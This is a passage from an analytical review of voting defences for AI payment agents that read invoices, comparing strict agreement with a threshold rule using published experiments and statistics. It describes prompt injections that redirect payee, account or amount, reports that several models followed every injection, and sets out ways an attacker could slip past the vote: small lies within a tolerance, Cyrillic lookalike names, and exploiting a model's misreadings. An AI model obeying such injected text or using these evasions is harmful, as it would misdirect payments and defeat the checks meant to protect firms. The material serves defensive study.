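A rule between these two could also consider how the dissenters voted, paying only when the leading value has at least three of five votes and is at least two votes ahead. It would pay on 3–1–1, where the dissenters disagree with each other, as they would if they had made separate mistakes, but not on 3–2, where they agree, as they would if the attacker's value had gained a vote by mistake. With the same p and r, this rule abstains in 2.3% of attacked cases and pays the attacker in about one in 140,000. Neither Pandey and colleagues nor He and Yu test such a rule, and these figures rest on the same assumption of independence.

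A single misreading can both take a vote from the correct answer and add one to a wrong answer, as when the model reads an honest receipt from Castings as one from Norbury Holdings. He and Yu therefore count each coinciding error twice and each scattered error once. By this count, the vote needs five sources to withstand one attacker and one coinciding misreading, and six to withstand a scattered misreading as well.

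He and Yu define each budget as a number that errors exceed with no more than a chosen probability. With four honest sources and p = 4%, the chance of more than one misreading is 0.9% and the chance of more than two is 0.025%. A firm that accepts a 1% failure rate under attack can set u = 1. For 0.1%, it must set u = 2, which again requires six sources when e = 1. A wrong payment usually costs more than a delayed one, so the chosen probability should be much smaller for e than for u. Small probabilities are hard to establish by testing, and He and Yu warn that a few hundred examples cannot support a claim of one failure in a million.

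Pandey and colleagues looked for cases in which two honest sources yielded the same wrong value and found none in 150 episodes per configuration, which puts the rate below about 2%. At q = 4 this test is conservative, because three misreadings would have to match the attacker's value. At q = 3 two are enough, so the event they tested for is nearly the dangerous one, and an upper limit of 2% is too high to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

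Some groups of voters make too many errors for any threshold to work. He and Yu illustrate this with invented figures for seven validators, one of them malicious. If all seven are copies of one model, with e = 5 and u = 2, safety requires seven votes, but the true action is guaranteed only four. For a mixed group with e = 2 and u = 1, a single trusted counter could require either four or five votes.

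### Were the threshold rule's refusals unavoidable?

Pandey and colleagues claim that the unique-threshold rule is "maximally live" because, whenever it abstains, two worlds fit the evidence, so no safe rule could have acted. This two-worlds argument does not cover abstentions caused by misreadings.

The rule can abstain on a field because two or more values reach N − k votes, or because none does. If N > 2k, two values cannot both reach N − k, since together they would need 2(N − k) votes, which is more than N. Every abstention on a voted field then means that no value fits the budget. The proof of Theorem 1 does not cover this case, because it needs two actions that both fit.

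When every source is read correctly and one is corrupt, a rule that requires three votes out of five never pays a wrong value, so it meets Pandey and colleagues' definition of safety for k = 1. The unique-threshold rule with k = 1 is equally safe by that definition, but it refuses more often because it abstains on a 3–2 split, where the three-vote rule pays.

The claim is true if we count only the tallies that the paper's model allows, in which honest sources always yield the true value. But with N > 2k the unique-threshold rule never abstains on those tallies, so the restricted claim doesn't apply to the refusals that a real system produces with five sources. It does apply to a 1–1 tie between two sources, where either value could be true under the model.

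The theorem becomes useful again if the designer counts misreadings as extra corruption. Allowing for one document controlled by the attacker and one misreading of any kind gives a budget of two. On a 3–2 split, only one value fits that budget, so paying it is justified. The designer gives up protection in cases where the attacker controls two documents and the model also errs. The proof does not determine how much error to plan for, so the designer has to choose.

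### How often do models misread a field?

Extraction benchmarks only roughly estimate p, because they compare one reading of each document with a reference answer, while a vote compares readings with each other. If the model leaves "Ltd" off the supplier's name in all five documents, a strict benchmark would count five errors and the vote would count none. Pandey and colleagues saw this in their test of reading errors, with the vendor name that contained Cyrillic characters. Claude Opus 4.8 changed the script consistently and never abstained, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed it inconsistently and abstained in 4% of cases.

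Published error rates run from under 1% to nearly half. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, tested two older models on 2,400 synthetic Spanish invoices. They scored each with F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing values. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 78% with instructions alone and 97.6% with three worked examples from other invoice layouts in the prompt. Results varied widely between fields. In a similar test with examples, precision, the share of returned values that were correct, was at least 99% for 62% of the fields but below 50% for 4% of them. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports 94% accuracy for LlamaExtractor, a commercial-style extraction tool, and 91% for individual line items.

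Payee names appear to be harder to read than amounts. Patel and colleagues rendered 750 synthetic cheques, some with visual distortions, and gave them to five commercial systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. F1 ranged from 0.87 to 0.99 for the amount and from 0.78 to 0.87 for the payee. If a system returns one payee for each cheque, F1 equals the share it gets right, so these scores would mean the systems misread 13% to 22% of payees. After training on about 3,000 similar cheques, two small open models scored 0.92 and 0.94.

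The worst figures come from the documents most like those in the Norbury case. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran two compact 2026 models on 500 real invoices with 19 types of field. After canonicalization, 52% of one model's extracted values and 54% of the other's matched the reference. On synthetic invoices and advertising order forms, the share was 60% to 64%.

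Many of these errors were values the model copied correctly from the wrong place. On the synthetic invoices, at least a third of the values that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite returned were printed on the page but wrong. In the cases Jin and colleagues describe, a model gave the time of printing as the date of issue, or a person's name as the vendor's. A prompt that defines one field precisely should prevent some of these errors. Their scoring also counted a name with an extra word as an error. A firm that asks only for the payee could therefore expect a lower p, but should not assume 4% without measuring it.

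With five sources and one assumed attacker, refusals become more frequent under every rule as p rises. The gap in refusal rates between the strict and lenient rules is far wider at p = 20% than at p = 1%.

| p | Honest case, q = 5 | Honest case, q = 4 | Honest case, q = 3 | Attacked case, q = 4 | Attacked case, q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 3.9% | 0.06% |
| 4% | 18.5% | 1.5% | 0.06% | 15.1% | 0.9% |
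| 10% | 41.0% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 34.4% | 5.2% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 26.3% | 5.8% | 59.0% | 18.1% |
| 40% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 31.7% | 87.0% | 52.5% |

If agents misread 1% of the time, as they can on well-defined fields, even strict agreement refuses only one honest case in twenty. Patel and colleagues' payee scores suggest a misreading rate of 13% to 22%, at which a four-vote rule would send a large share of sound invoices to a clerk. At 40%, there is little point in voting. Neither study tested the most capable models of autumn 2026, which may well do better.

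Some outputs are malformed and can't count as votes for any value. In *ExtractBench* (2026), only 107 of 210 outputs from six models were in valid form, but those extraction tasks were long and complicated. A call that returns one payee name should rarely fail this way. When it does, the true value loses a vote and no rival gains one, so the failure counts against u and doesn't change e.

Account numbers carry a different risk because software can mistake the digit 0 for the letter O. This was a frequent cause of error in *From Chaos to Automation* (2025), which reports 80% accuracy on international bank account numbers. That system found the numbers by matching text patterns, not with a language model, so its accuracy may not carry over to agents that use one. The confusion is still worth testing for, since the account number is the field with no second source.

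Rereading a document can correct a misreading only if the model doesn't repeat the mistake. A model's output can still vary between runs when its temperature is set to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next fragment of text. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) attributes this variation to rounding differences in parallel arithmetic, to providers that route calls to different hardware, and to the way one early change alters everything after it. A payee name is short, so an early change has less text after it to alter.

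In measurements so far, repeated runs differ little on simple fields and a lot on difficult ones. In *Text mining methods for automated data extraction from health technology assessment reports*, a second run changed 19 of 840 values, and 14 of those changes (1.7% of all values) altered the meaning. *OpenRad*, which catalogues AI models for radiology, found that titles, authors and links were typically identical across runs, while free-text descriptions varied. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports that repeated sessions agreed well on background facts about medical studies and much less on numerical results. For legal issues in court judgments, *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) found that two runs of one model at temperature zero agreed with an F1 of 78%, compared with 88% for two human experts.

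A payee copied from an invoice resembles a title more than a legal issue, so a second run would probably return the same name, even if it was wrong. Jin and colleagues read each page five times and found that agreement among the readings was a weak signal of correctness. Given one correct and one incorrect value, agreement ranked the correct one higher between 54% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They explain that many errors are systematic, so the model returns the same wrong value on every attempt. Rereading a dissenting document will therefore correct some accidental misreadings but few systematic ones.

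Systematic errors also weaken the case for the threshold rule, because they tend to affect the same payments. Suppose the model misreads the names of one supplier in ten in 40% of documents and never misreads the others. The average p is still 4%. With five sources, strict agreement now refuses 9.2% of honest cases instead of 18.5%, because the errors fall on fewer payments. The threshold rule with k = 1 refuses 6.6% instead of 1.5%, because a second error now often accompanies the first. Strict agreement therefore refuses less than one and a half times as many honest cases as the threshold rule, down from about twelve times as many. A designer needs to know how misreadings are spread across suppliers as well as how common they are.

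Bunching is worst when every document is misread the same way, because the votes then agree and neither rule refuses. Patel and colleagues tested one of the small models they had trained on cheques on 400 cheques from a different collection. Every training example had been dated 2024, and the model gave the date 06/05/2024 for all 400. Five documents read that way would produce a 5–0 tally for a wrong date, which strict agreement would accept, as would any threshold.

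## What did the experiments with live models find?

Pandey and colleagues tested both rules on live models, in what appears to be the only published study to do so. Neither rule let a wrong payment through, and the threshold rule refused fewer sound ones. That difference rests on very few refusals, though. The worst model under strict agreement refused four of 33 clean cases, and the worst under the threshold rule refused one of 26.

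### How the study worked

The five models were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all accessed through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Each test case, or episode, consisted of a payment (a payee, an account and an amount) and N documents as evidence. A program generated the episodes from fixed seeds, so every model read the same documents.

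In an attacked episode, one document carried an injection meant to change the payee, the destination account or the amount. The model read each document in a separate call, and the vote used those readings. In one further call, the model read all the documents together and proposed a payment. This joint reading represented an undefended agent, which pays whatever the model proposes.

Each model ran 80 episodes per rule. Strict agreement used three documents per payment, with 47 episodes attacked and 33 clean. The threshold rule used five documents and a budget of one, with 54 episodes attacked and 26 clean. The study took about 4,000 calls. One call per document plus one joint call per episode gives exactly 4,000, so each model evidently read each document only once and returned all three fields together.

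With five sources, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Unsafe payments by the undefended agent (of 54) | Injections followed in isolated reading (of 54) | Unsafe payments under the threshold rule (of 54) | False abstentions under the threshold rule (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54 (100%) | 54 | none | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54 (100%) | 54 | none | none |
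| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53 (98%) | 54 | none | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 39 (72%) | 54 | none | none |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | none | none | 1 (3.8%) |

With three sources, strict agreement executed nothing unsafe and refused between 0% and 12% of clean episodes, depending on the model. Pandey and colleagues don't break this range down by model.

Four models reported the attacker's value whenever they read the altered document, and that single dissenting vote makes strict agreement abstain. The threshold rule still paid correctly in most of the same situations and abstained in 0% to 6% of them (at most three of 54 episodes).

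Opus 4.8 never followed the injection, so its reading of the altered document still supported the true value. Its attacked episodes therefore contained no hostile votes under either rule, so the evidence that voting stops an attack comes from the other four models.

The documents also made voting easier than it would be in the Norbury case, where only the invoice gives the account number. The attacks targeted all three fields, yet the threshold rule almost always recovered the correct payment, so several documents must have stated the account and the amount as well as the payee.

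### Why GPT-5.5 sometimes resisted in the joint reading

GPT-5.5 reported the attacker's value in all 54 isolated readings of an altered document, but proposed it in only 39 of the 54 joint readings. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to the four sound documents that the model also sees in a joint reading, which contradict the false value. They rule out garbled output because their code could parse every joint response in those episodes.

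If contradiction helped, fewer sound documents should help less. With three documents, only two contradict the altered one, and GPT-5.5 proposed the attacker's value in 40 of 47 joint readings (85%). The rate changed in the expected direction, but a difference that large would appear by chance in roughly one comparison in eight even if the number of documents had no effect.

The other models that followed injections got almost no benefit from seeing all the documents at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Haiku 4.5 proposed the attacker's value every time, even though four documents contradicted it, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in all but one episode. With these models, a firm that pasted its documents into one prompt and relied on the model to notice the one that disagrees would have lost nearly every attacked payment.

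The vote uses only the isolated readings, not the joint reading. If a model accepts the altered document, the true value loses one vote, whether or not the model would have changed its answer after seeing the other documents.

### How much of the gap between the rules could be chance?

In the main comparison, models falsely abstained in 0–12% of clean episodes under strict agreement and in at most 4% under the threshold rule. The 12% and 4% figures are the worst results among five models, each tested on a few dozen clean episodes. The 95% intervals below are exact binomial intervals, calculated from the counts that the published percentages imply.

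| | Strict agreement, N = 3 | Threshold rule, N = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean episodes per model | 33 | 26 |
| False abstentions, worst model | 4 | 1 |
| Rate | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| 95% interval | 3.4% to 28.2% | 0.1% to 19.6% |

The intervals overlap over most of their length, though overlap alone doesn't prove that the two rates are the same. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.37 for the difference. If the rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur in more than a third of such comparisons. Detecting a true difference between 12% and 4% four times out of five would require about 165 clean episodes under each rule.

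Picking the worst model also exaggerates the rate. If all five models had a true refusal rate of 5% on clean cases under strict agreement, and their errors were independent, at least one would still refuse four or more of 33 cases about a third of the time.

Pooling the models would give larger numbers, but the five models read the same documents and tend to make errors on the same ones. For the same reason, Pandey and colleagues do not treat their pooled zero for unsafe executions as a single significance test. The pooled counts are still suggestive. The threshold rule refused one of 130 clean episodes, and strict agreement refused between four and 16 of 165, depending on the results for the three models between the best and the worst. Four refusals would be no evidence of a difference, but 16 would be fairly strong evidence even after some allowance for shared errors. Publishing the counts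 for each model at N = 3 would narrow this range without any new experiment.

Which model did worst also looks like luck. Opus 4.8 was the only model to refuse a clean payment under the threshold rule, but in a separate test of reading errors by the same authors, Haiku 4.5 sometimes abstained and Opus never did. A further run of 80 new episodes per model, done mainly to compare voting with other defences, gives some support to the low rates. The threshold rule paid correctly in 96% to 100% of those episodes, failing in at most three of 80 for any model.

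### Did the number of sources favour one of the rules?

Strict agreement was tested with three sources and the threshold rule with five, so the published comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the number of sources. The two rules were also tested on different episodes, and no payment was put through both.

The difference in source counts probably made the gap in refusals look smaller, because extra sources raise refusals under both rules and strict agreement was tested with fewer. If each source is independently misread 4% of the time in a vote on a single field, the expected gap is 11 points when both rules use three sources and 17 when both use five, compared with 10 for the combination that Pandey and colleagues ran.

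This suggests a fair test would find a larger difference, but it isn't evidence that one exists. The threshold rule loses much of its advantage if the errors are concentrated on a few suppliers, and 26 clean episodes aren't enough to tell whether they are.

### Do the rates fit a misreading probability of 1% to 4%?

With N = 3 and a single voted field, a misreading probability of 1% predicts one refusal in 33 clean episodes under strict agreement, and 4% predicts about four. The worst model had four refusals, but this match doesn't test the calculation, because 4% is roughly the misreading probability implied by a 12% refusal rate.

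The threshold run provides a separate but weak check. Across all five models, the same calculation predicts 0.1 refusals in 130 clean episodes at 1% and 1.9 at 4%. The run produced one refusal, which is consistent with any value from 1% to 4%.

Attacked episodes are more informative, because a single misreading of the attacked field is then enough to cause an abstention. But strict agreement on three fields across three documents needs nine correct readings, so a 12% refusal rate could come from misreading every field 1.4% of the time, or from misreading payees 4.2% of the time and the other fields never. The second explanation is plausible because the one reading problem Pandey and colleagues describe involved a vendor's name.

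If a third of the attacks hit each field, the threshold rule should abstain in 5.9% of attacked episodes under the first possibility and 6.3% under the second. Both rates amount to about three episodes in 54, and the worst model abstained in at most three. The two runs are therefore consistent under the same simple model of misreading. The agreement is loose, because three in 54 is compatible with any true rate from 1% to 15%, and the worst model in one run may not have been the worst in the other.

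A misreading rate of 4% spread over all three fields fits the results less well, because strict agreement would then refuse about ten of 33 clean episodes, more than twice as many as it did with the worst model.

These results apply only to documents that a program wrote. Payees were much harder to read on the cheque images that Patel and colleagues used, so these rates are not a reliable guide for a firm with scanned paperwork.

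### What zero unsafe payments can establish

Neither rule led to a wrong payment with any model. When an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/n. For one model, the upper limit on the unsafe rate is therefore about 5.6% under the threshold rule (54 attacked episodes), or one fraudulent payment in every 18 attacks, and about 6.4% under strict agreement (47 attacked episodes).

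The true rates are probably far lower, but the reason is arithmetic that the experiment barely tests. With five sources, the threshold rule pays the attacker's value only if the model also reads that value from three of the four sound documents. If the model misread sound documents this way as often as 20% of the time, which would be terrible performance, the rule would make a wrong payment in 2.7% of attacked episodes, and a run of 54 would still contain none about 23% of the time. The absence of wrong payments is therefore weak evidence about how often such misreadings happen. The separate reading test is better evidence, since no sound document yielded the attacker's value in 654 readings per configuration.

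The zero does confirm that the system worked when the model was fooled. Four models accepted every injection they encountered, and the vote-counting code did not pass on the false values.

The attacker in these runs used prepared injections and did not adjust them to the model, which Pandey and colleagues name as a limitation of the study. They also tested an adaptive attacker in 2,000 simulated cases. It could rewrite everything in its one source, issue copies and revise its attempt after each refusal, but it never obtained a wrong payment. No language model read documents in that simulation, so the attacker had no reading errors to exploit.

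An attacker would gain nothing by adapting the wording against the four models that already followed every injection, because the attacker's source controls only one vote. It would be better to choose which payment to attack. An attacker who knew how inconsistently Haiku 4.5 reads the Cyrillic vendor name could alter one document about that vendor and rely on the model's own errors to block the payment. Under the threshold rule, this attack would succeed much more often than the 0% to 6% measured on an average mix of vendors.

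### Results on newer models

The paper was posted on 28 September 2026, and no replication or public copy of the readings seems to have appeared in the days since. The five models already have successors from the same companies. The closest test of those successors is in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), which covers Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

Zanolini instead had each model approve or reject a proposed payment based on one of three records: the invoice e-mail, the vendor's entry in the accounting system or a page from the supplier's portal. Checking a proposed name against a document is probably easier than extracting the name, because the model can treat two spellings as the same company. The method is better suited to comparing voting rules, since Zanolini stored the verdicts and applied every rule to the same ones.

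Requiring all three approvals blocked 31% of correct payments in the pool of Opus 5.5 and Astra and 32% with Argon. Requiring two of three blocked none, and neither rule approved a fraud. The blocked payments resulted from forgeries, not misreadings. The experimenter had forged one record in just under a third of the correct payments, and the agent that read it rejected the payment. The size of the benefit from tolerating one dissenter therefore depends on how often forgeries occur, and a firm that met fewer than the test included would lose fewer payments by requiring all three approvals.

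Opus 5.5 and Astra made no mistakes when the record was not forged. Zanolini's counts imply that each model gave 455 verdicts on correct payments with an unforged record, all of them approvals. If those verdicts were independent, the error rate would be below about 0.7%, and requiring unanimity over three sources would refuse at most about 2% of honest cases. The cases were variations on only 20 payment tasks, so the true upper limits are higher. Even so, with the latest models, strict agreement may cause few false abstentions on tidy records of this kind.

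The small models in the same study were less reliable. Four models that run on a personal computer each checked 20 correct, untampered payments against each of the three records, and wrongly rejected a payment in eight of the 240 checks. That is 3.3%, within the range considered above, but Llama 3.1 8B made five of the eight errors, three on the accounting record and two on the invoice. A three-source check that used only Llama would therefore have refused between three and five of the 20 payments under unanimity, depending on whether the errors fell on the same payments, and at most two if two approvals were enough. This compares the two rules directly on the same verdicts, with no attacker involved, but 20 payments are even fewer than the 26 in the threshold run of Pandey and colleagues.

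The prompt affected the results as much as the choice of model did. With Zanolini's first prompt, Ministral 3 8B rejected 12 of 60 correct payments because it treated the fictional account numbers as invalid. After Zanolini told the models to compare the fields one by one and to expect fictional account numbers, Ministral rejected 2 of 60.

Prompts may also help explain why two studies got different results on injections. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed every injection in the payment study, but in Zanolini's test no planted text changed any of its verdicts, and the newer closed models resisted almost as completely. Zanolini's prompt warned that the documents were data, not instructions, but the attacks also differed, so it is unclear which change explains the results. Forged records still fooled every model that read them. A second source is therefore still needed even when models resist injections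 better, because a model that reads a forged invoice correctly will report the forger's account number.

### An experiment that would separate the rules

The cleanest comparison would apply both rules to the same stored readings from the same number of sources. The threshold rule would then accept every payment that strict agreement accepts, because a unanimous value always meets the lower threshold. The experiment would only have to measure how much more often the threshold rule accepts. With five sources and a budget of one, that difference is the share of clean episodes in which at least one field has one dissenting source and no field has more than one.

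Pandey and colleagues could take a first measurement without calling a model again. Their threshold run contains five readings for each of 26 clean episodes per model. If a model misread one field 1% to 4% of the time, strict agreement on those readings would refuse between one and five of the 26 episodes. They could also apply both rules to every set of three documents from the five, which would separate the effect of the number of sources from the effect of the rule. The ten sets overlap, so they would not count as ten independent trials.

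A precise answer needs more episodes than the existing five-source run, which had 400 isolated readings per model. If one clean episode in twenty has a single reading that disagrees with the others, estimating that share to within two percentage points would take about 440 clean episodes, or 2,200 isolated readings per model. The threshold rule's false abstentions are rarer, and measuring a rate of 1.5% to within half a percentage point would take about 2,300 clean episodes. The suppliers and document layouts should vary as widely as the firm's real ones, because repeating a few templates adds little information about new cases.

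The attacked half of the experiment needs only one extra reading per document, because the model reads each document in isolation and one cannot influence how it reads another. The experimenter has the model read an altered version of each document once and substitutes that reading for the honest one. Each clean episode yields five attacked episodes, one for each document the attacker might have reached, with the other four readings unchanged. Any change in the outcome must come from the altered document, and the experimenter can count how many of the refusals needed a misreading as well as the altered document.

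## When should two different readings count as the same value?

The threshold rule tolerates misreadings by allowing up to k sources to disagree with the rest, however large their errors. The code can also handle some misreadings before the vote, by treating two readings that look different as the same value. This looser comparison can tolerate errors in every source at once, but only if they are small or the designer foresaw them.

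Suppose three quarters of the misreadings in a payee vote are variant spellings of the right name. Code that merges those variants lowers the misreading probability from 4% to 1%, and strict agreement over five sources then refuses 4.9% of honest cases instead of 18.5%. Merging them does not reduce safety as long as the merged readings refer to the same company.

### Amounts, account numbers and names

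Pandey and colleagues compare amounts by numeric value, so "€18,400.00" matches "18400". To do this, the code has to know local conventions, because "18.400" means 18,400 on a German invoice and 18.4 on a British one. Dates such as 03/04/2026 are ambiguous in the same way. If the model converts the amounts and dates itself, each wrong conversion becomes another misreading. It's safer to have the model copy the characters as printed and let the code convert them, using a format recorded in advance for each source.

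A number also doesn't specify the currency, so the currency needs its own field. One attack simulated by Pandey and colleagues changed the currency but not the number. A baseline that blocked only unapproved destinations executed the altered payment, while their system abstained.

For account numbers, the code keeps only the letters and digits, because spaces and hyphens carry no information. An international bank account number also contains two check digits calculated from the rest, so the code can detect and discard nearly every reading with a single wrong character. It should tolerate no other differences, because a number that differs from the right one by one character is either invalid or somebody else's account.

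Names are harder to compare. Ignoring case and extra spaces is safe, and so is treating "Ltd" as "Limited". But if the code drops the legal form, it treats Norbury Castings Ltd and Norbury Castings GmbH as the same company, when the second could be a different company that the attacker set up.

A firm can avoid this by listing the accepted spellings for each supplier and converting every reading to a supplier number. That works only for suppliers the firm already knows. In one of Pandey and colleagues' runs, 13 of the 36 clean payments were to payees that nobody had registered, and all 13 went through under the vote.

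### One name in two alphabets

Pandey and colleagues' code counted the Cyrillic and Latin spellings of one vendor's name as different payees. Both Gemini models always copied the Cyrillic characters as printed. Claude Opus 4.8 changed them to Latin letters in 7.5% of readings. That percentage evidently covers readings of all vendors, since the model treated this vendor's name consistently.

The Latin readings from Opus agreed, so the rule never abstained. Claude Haiku 4.5 mixed the two alphabets, and the rule abstained on about six of its 150 payments (4%). Neither model caused a wrong payment, since both spellings named the right company. In a vote, a model that makes the same change every time does better than one that makes it only occasionally.

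Consistency helps only while the readings are compared with each other. The payee's name must also match the bank's record of the account holder, so a unanimous Latin reading could still fail if the bank holds the name in Cyrillic. A firm that used Opus for some documents and Gemini for others would also get a split vote on this vendor, although each model is consistent.

Pandey and colleagues recommend converting scripts as well as case. The conversion needs a fixed table, because the surname Щербаков can become Shcherbakov in English, Schtscherbakow in German and Ščerbakov in scholarly writing. Here too the model should copy what is printed and leave the conversion to the code, because readings will still differ if the model's spelling doesn't match the table's.

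Matching characters by appearance is riskier. The Cyrillic letter "о" looks exactly like the Latin "o", so an attacker can write "Nоrbury" with the Cyrillic letter. Code that merges lookalikes will count the forged name as the real one, and the altered invoice no longer registers as a disagreement. This does little harm if the agent pays only accounts on an approved list, but it is dangerous if the name determines where the money goes.

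### Readings that honestly differ

Some quantities have no single correct reading. A carrier, a laboratory and a customs officer can weigh the same castings honestly and get three different figures. Keith Marzullo's *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990) addresses this problem for physical sensors by having each one report an interval instead of a number. If at most f of the N sensors are faulty, Marzullo's method finds the points that lie in at least N − f intervals and returns the smallest interval that contains them all.

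Suppose Norbury charges by weight, all five documents state the weight, and the code gives each reading a margin of 20 kg. The attacker has altered the invoice.

| Document | Reading (kg) | Interval (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | 9,200 | 9,180 to 9,220 |
| Delivery receipt | 9,187 | 9,167 to 9,207 |
| Inspection certificate | 9,210 | 9,190 to 9,230 |
| Customs entry | 9,195 | 9,175 to 9,215 |
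| Invoice (altered) | 9,600 | 9,580 to 9,620 |

At least four intervals cover every weight from 9,190 to 9,207 kg, and no others. The invoice has no effect on the result.

This is the threshold rule with a tolerance, where f is the budget k. With zero margins, each interval is a single value, and only a value with at least N − k votes survives. The earlier proof still applies. If every honest interval contains the true weight, at least N − k intervals do, so the true weight survives. When N > 2k, any other surviving weight lies in at least one honest interval. That interval also contains the true weight, so the two weights differ by at most its width, here 40 kg.

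A tolerance therefore weakens the guarantee. The rule now returns a value close to the true one, rather than the exact value, and an attacker can exploit the difference with a smaller lie. If the invoice lists 9,215 kg, its interval runs from 9,195 to 9,235, and four intervals now cover everything from 9,190 to 9,215, so the attacker has raised the upper end by 8 kg. The vote can't detect this, because an honest scale could have given the same reading.

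### What a 2% tolerance is worth to an attacker

The price of the castings appears only on the purchase order and the invoice. Suppose both list €18,400, and the firm treats amounts within 2% of the order as matching because freight charges often change the total slightly. An attacker changes the invoice to €18,768. The two documents still match, so the agent executes the payment even under strict agreement. If it pays the invoiced amount, it overpays by €368. With exact matching, it would have abstained. Over a thousand such invoices, the attacker collects €368,000 without causing any disagreement.

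More documents would not expose the overcharge, because the altered invoice is within 2% of every honest one, but they would help the agent choose what to pay. If N > 2k, corrupted readings are a minority, so the median can't be higher than the highest honest reading. With five documents, four of them honest at €18,400, the agent can accept the match and pay the median, €18,400.

With only two documents, it could pay the lower figure. A supplier who overcharges then gains nothing, but a supplier with a genuine €368 freight charge isn't paid for it either. The evidence is the same in both cases, so no comparison rule can distinguish the genuine charge from the false one. Pandey and colleagues accept this limit in their check on the amount.

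Similarity scores for names have the same weakness, and its cost is harder to estimate. A common score counts the letters that must be added, removed or changed to turn one name into another. "Norbury Castinqs", a plausible misreading, is one letter away from the correct name, "Norbury Castings". "Norbury Casting", which an attacker could register as a company, is also one letter away. Any cutoff that accepts the first also accepts the second, and the possible loss is the whole payment instead of 2% of it.

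Asking a language model whether two names mean the same company might separate these cases more often. But the attacker writes one of the names, so the attacker's text would reach the component that decides whether the documents agree, which isolated reading is meant to prevent.

### Honest readings on opposite sides of a cut-off

Whatever tolerance a voter uses, correct readings can fall on both sides of its limit. *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) describes this difficulty in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. Correct programs can calculate slightly different numbers because they round at different steps. If a valve must open when the pressure exceeds 100, one program may calculate 99.999 and another 100.001. They then take different branches and can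 produce completely different outputs, although neither contains a mistake.

Rounding the numbers first only changes where close readings stop matching. Any rounding scheme with more than one possible result must switch from one result to the next at some point, and readings on either side of that point round differently however close they are. For example, rounding to whole euros turns €18,400.49 into €18,400 and €18,400.51 into €18,401.

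In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which several machines each convert text into 768 numbers, round them and calculate a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if any rounded number changes. When they processed the same text in a second software environment, no number changed by more than 0.00000036. Even so, assuming a plausible average difference and rounding to the nearest millionth, they calculate that two honest machines would produce the same hash at most about once in 2,000 attempts. Rounding to the nearest hundredth raises the figure to about 97%, but it can move the result by about a fifth of the distance that the system allows between matching answers.

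A payment agent has an easier task, because one program does all the counting. A reading just outside the tolerance can cause a false abstention, but it can't leave two machines with different decisions. The designer can avoid many of these abstentions by applying limits after the vote. If each model call answers whether the amount exceeds an approval limit of €18,400, readings of €18,399.99 and €18,400.01 become opposite votes. The calls can return the amount instead, so that the code settles on a value first and compares it with the limit once.

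### Similarity between free-text answers

In the main experiments by Xu and colleagues, the values are paragraphs. Ten agents, two of them hostile, each judge a claim about the climate and give their reasons. A program called an encoder converts each answer into a direction in a mathematical space, and the angle between two directions measures how much the answers differ. Answers count as agreeing if they lie within 0.65 radians (about 37 degrees) of a central one.

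Honest answers were too spread out for this to work. Half lay more than 0.528 radians from the centre of the honest group, and a tenth more than 0.992. The hostile answers kept the honest verdict, cited real evidence and changed only the reasoning. Their median distance was between 0.58 and 0.85 radians, depending on the type of attack.

A radius of 0.53 would therefore reject about half of the honest answers. A radius of 0.99 would keep nine in ten of them but also admit more than half of every type of attack. The chosen radius of 0.65 admitted 90% of the attacks that imitated the honest style and quietly widened or narrowed the conclusion. These figures come from only 10 claims and 40 attacks, all written by the old model GPT-4o mini. On 50 claims, the radius needed to keep nine in ten honest answers was 0.94, which leads to the same conclusion.

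Xu and colleagues got better results with a much simpler measure, which compared each answer's words with those that most of the other answers used. At a setting that rejected 5% of honest answers, word overlap caught 38% to 80% of attacks, depending on the type, while the encoder caught 0% to 8%. They explain that developers train encoders to ignore differences in wording, and these attacks consisted of small changes in wording. An attacker who copied the honest answers' vocabulary and reversed their meaning would probably defeat word overlap too, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

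Two readings can also match a third without matching each other. At a 2% tolerance, €18,400 matches €18,768 and €18,768 matches €19,143, but €18,400 and €19,143 differ by 4%. Code that links each reading to its neighbours could put five amounts spanning more than 8% in one group. Xu and colleagues found this fault in their own program, which linked neighbouring answers instead of measuring each answer's distance from a centre. Of the attacks that replaced the reasoning, 30% to 40% fell within the permitted radius of the honest centre, but 70% to 80% joined the accepted group.

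### Shorter answers, closer agreement

Xu and colleagues then kept the same model, encoder and evidence and changed only the form of the answer. This smaller experiment used eight claims and a new set of honest answers, so its distances cannot be compared with the earlier ones.

| Form of answer | Honest median (radians) | Honest 90th percentile | Attack median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose of up to 120 words | 0.430 | 0.679 | 0.671 |
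| Fixed slots, no prose | 0.329 | 0.626 | 0.674 |
| Up to six words | 0.020 | 0.435 | 0.689 |

The median honest distance fell about twentyfold from prose to short answers, while attack distances stayed the same. The 90th percentile of honest distance fell by only about a third. Most short answers were nearly identical, but one in ten still differed a good deal from the rest, and one such answer is enough to make a strict vote abstain.

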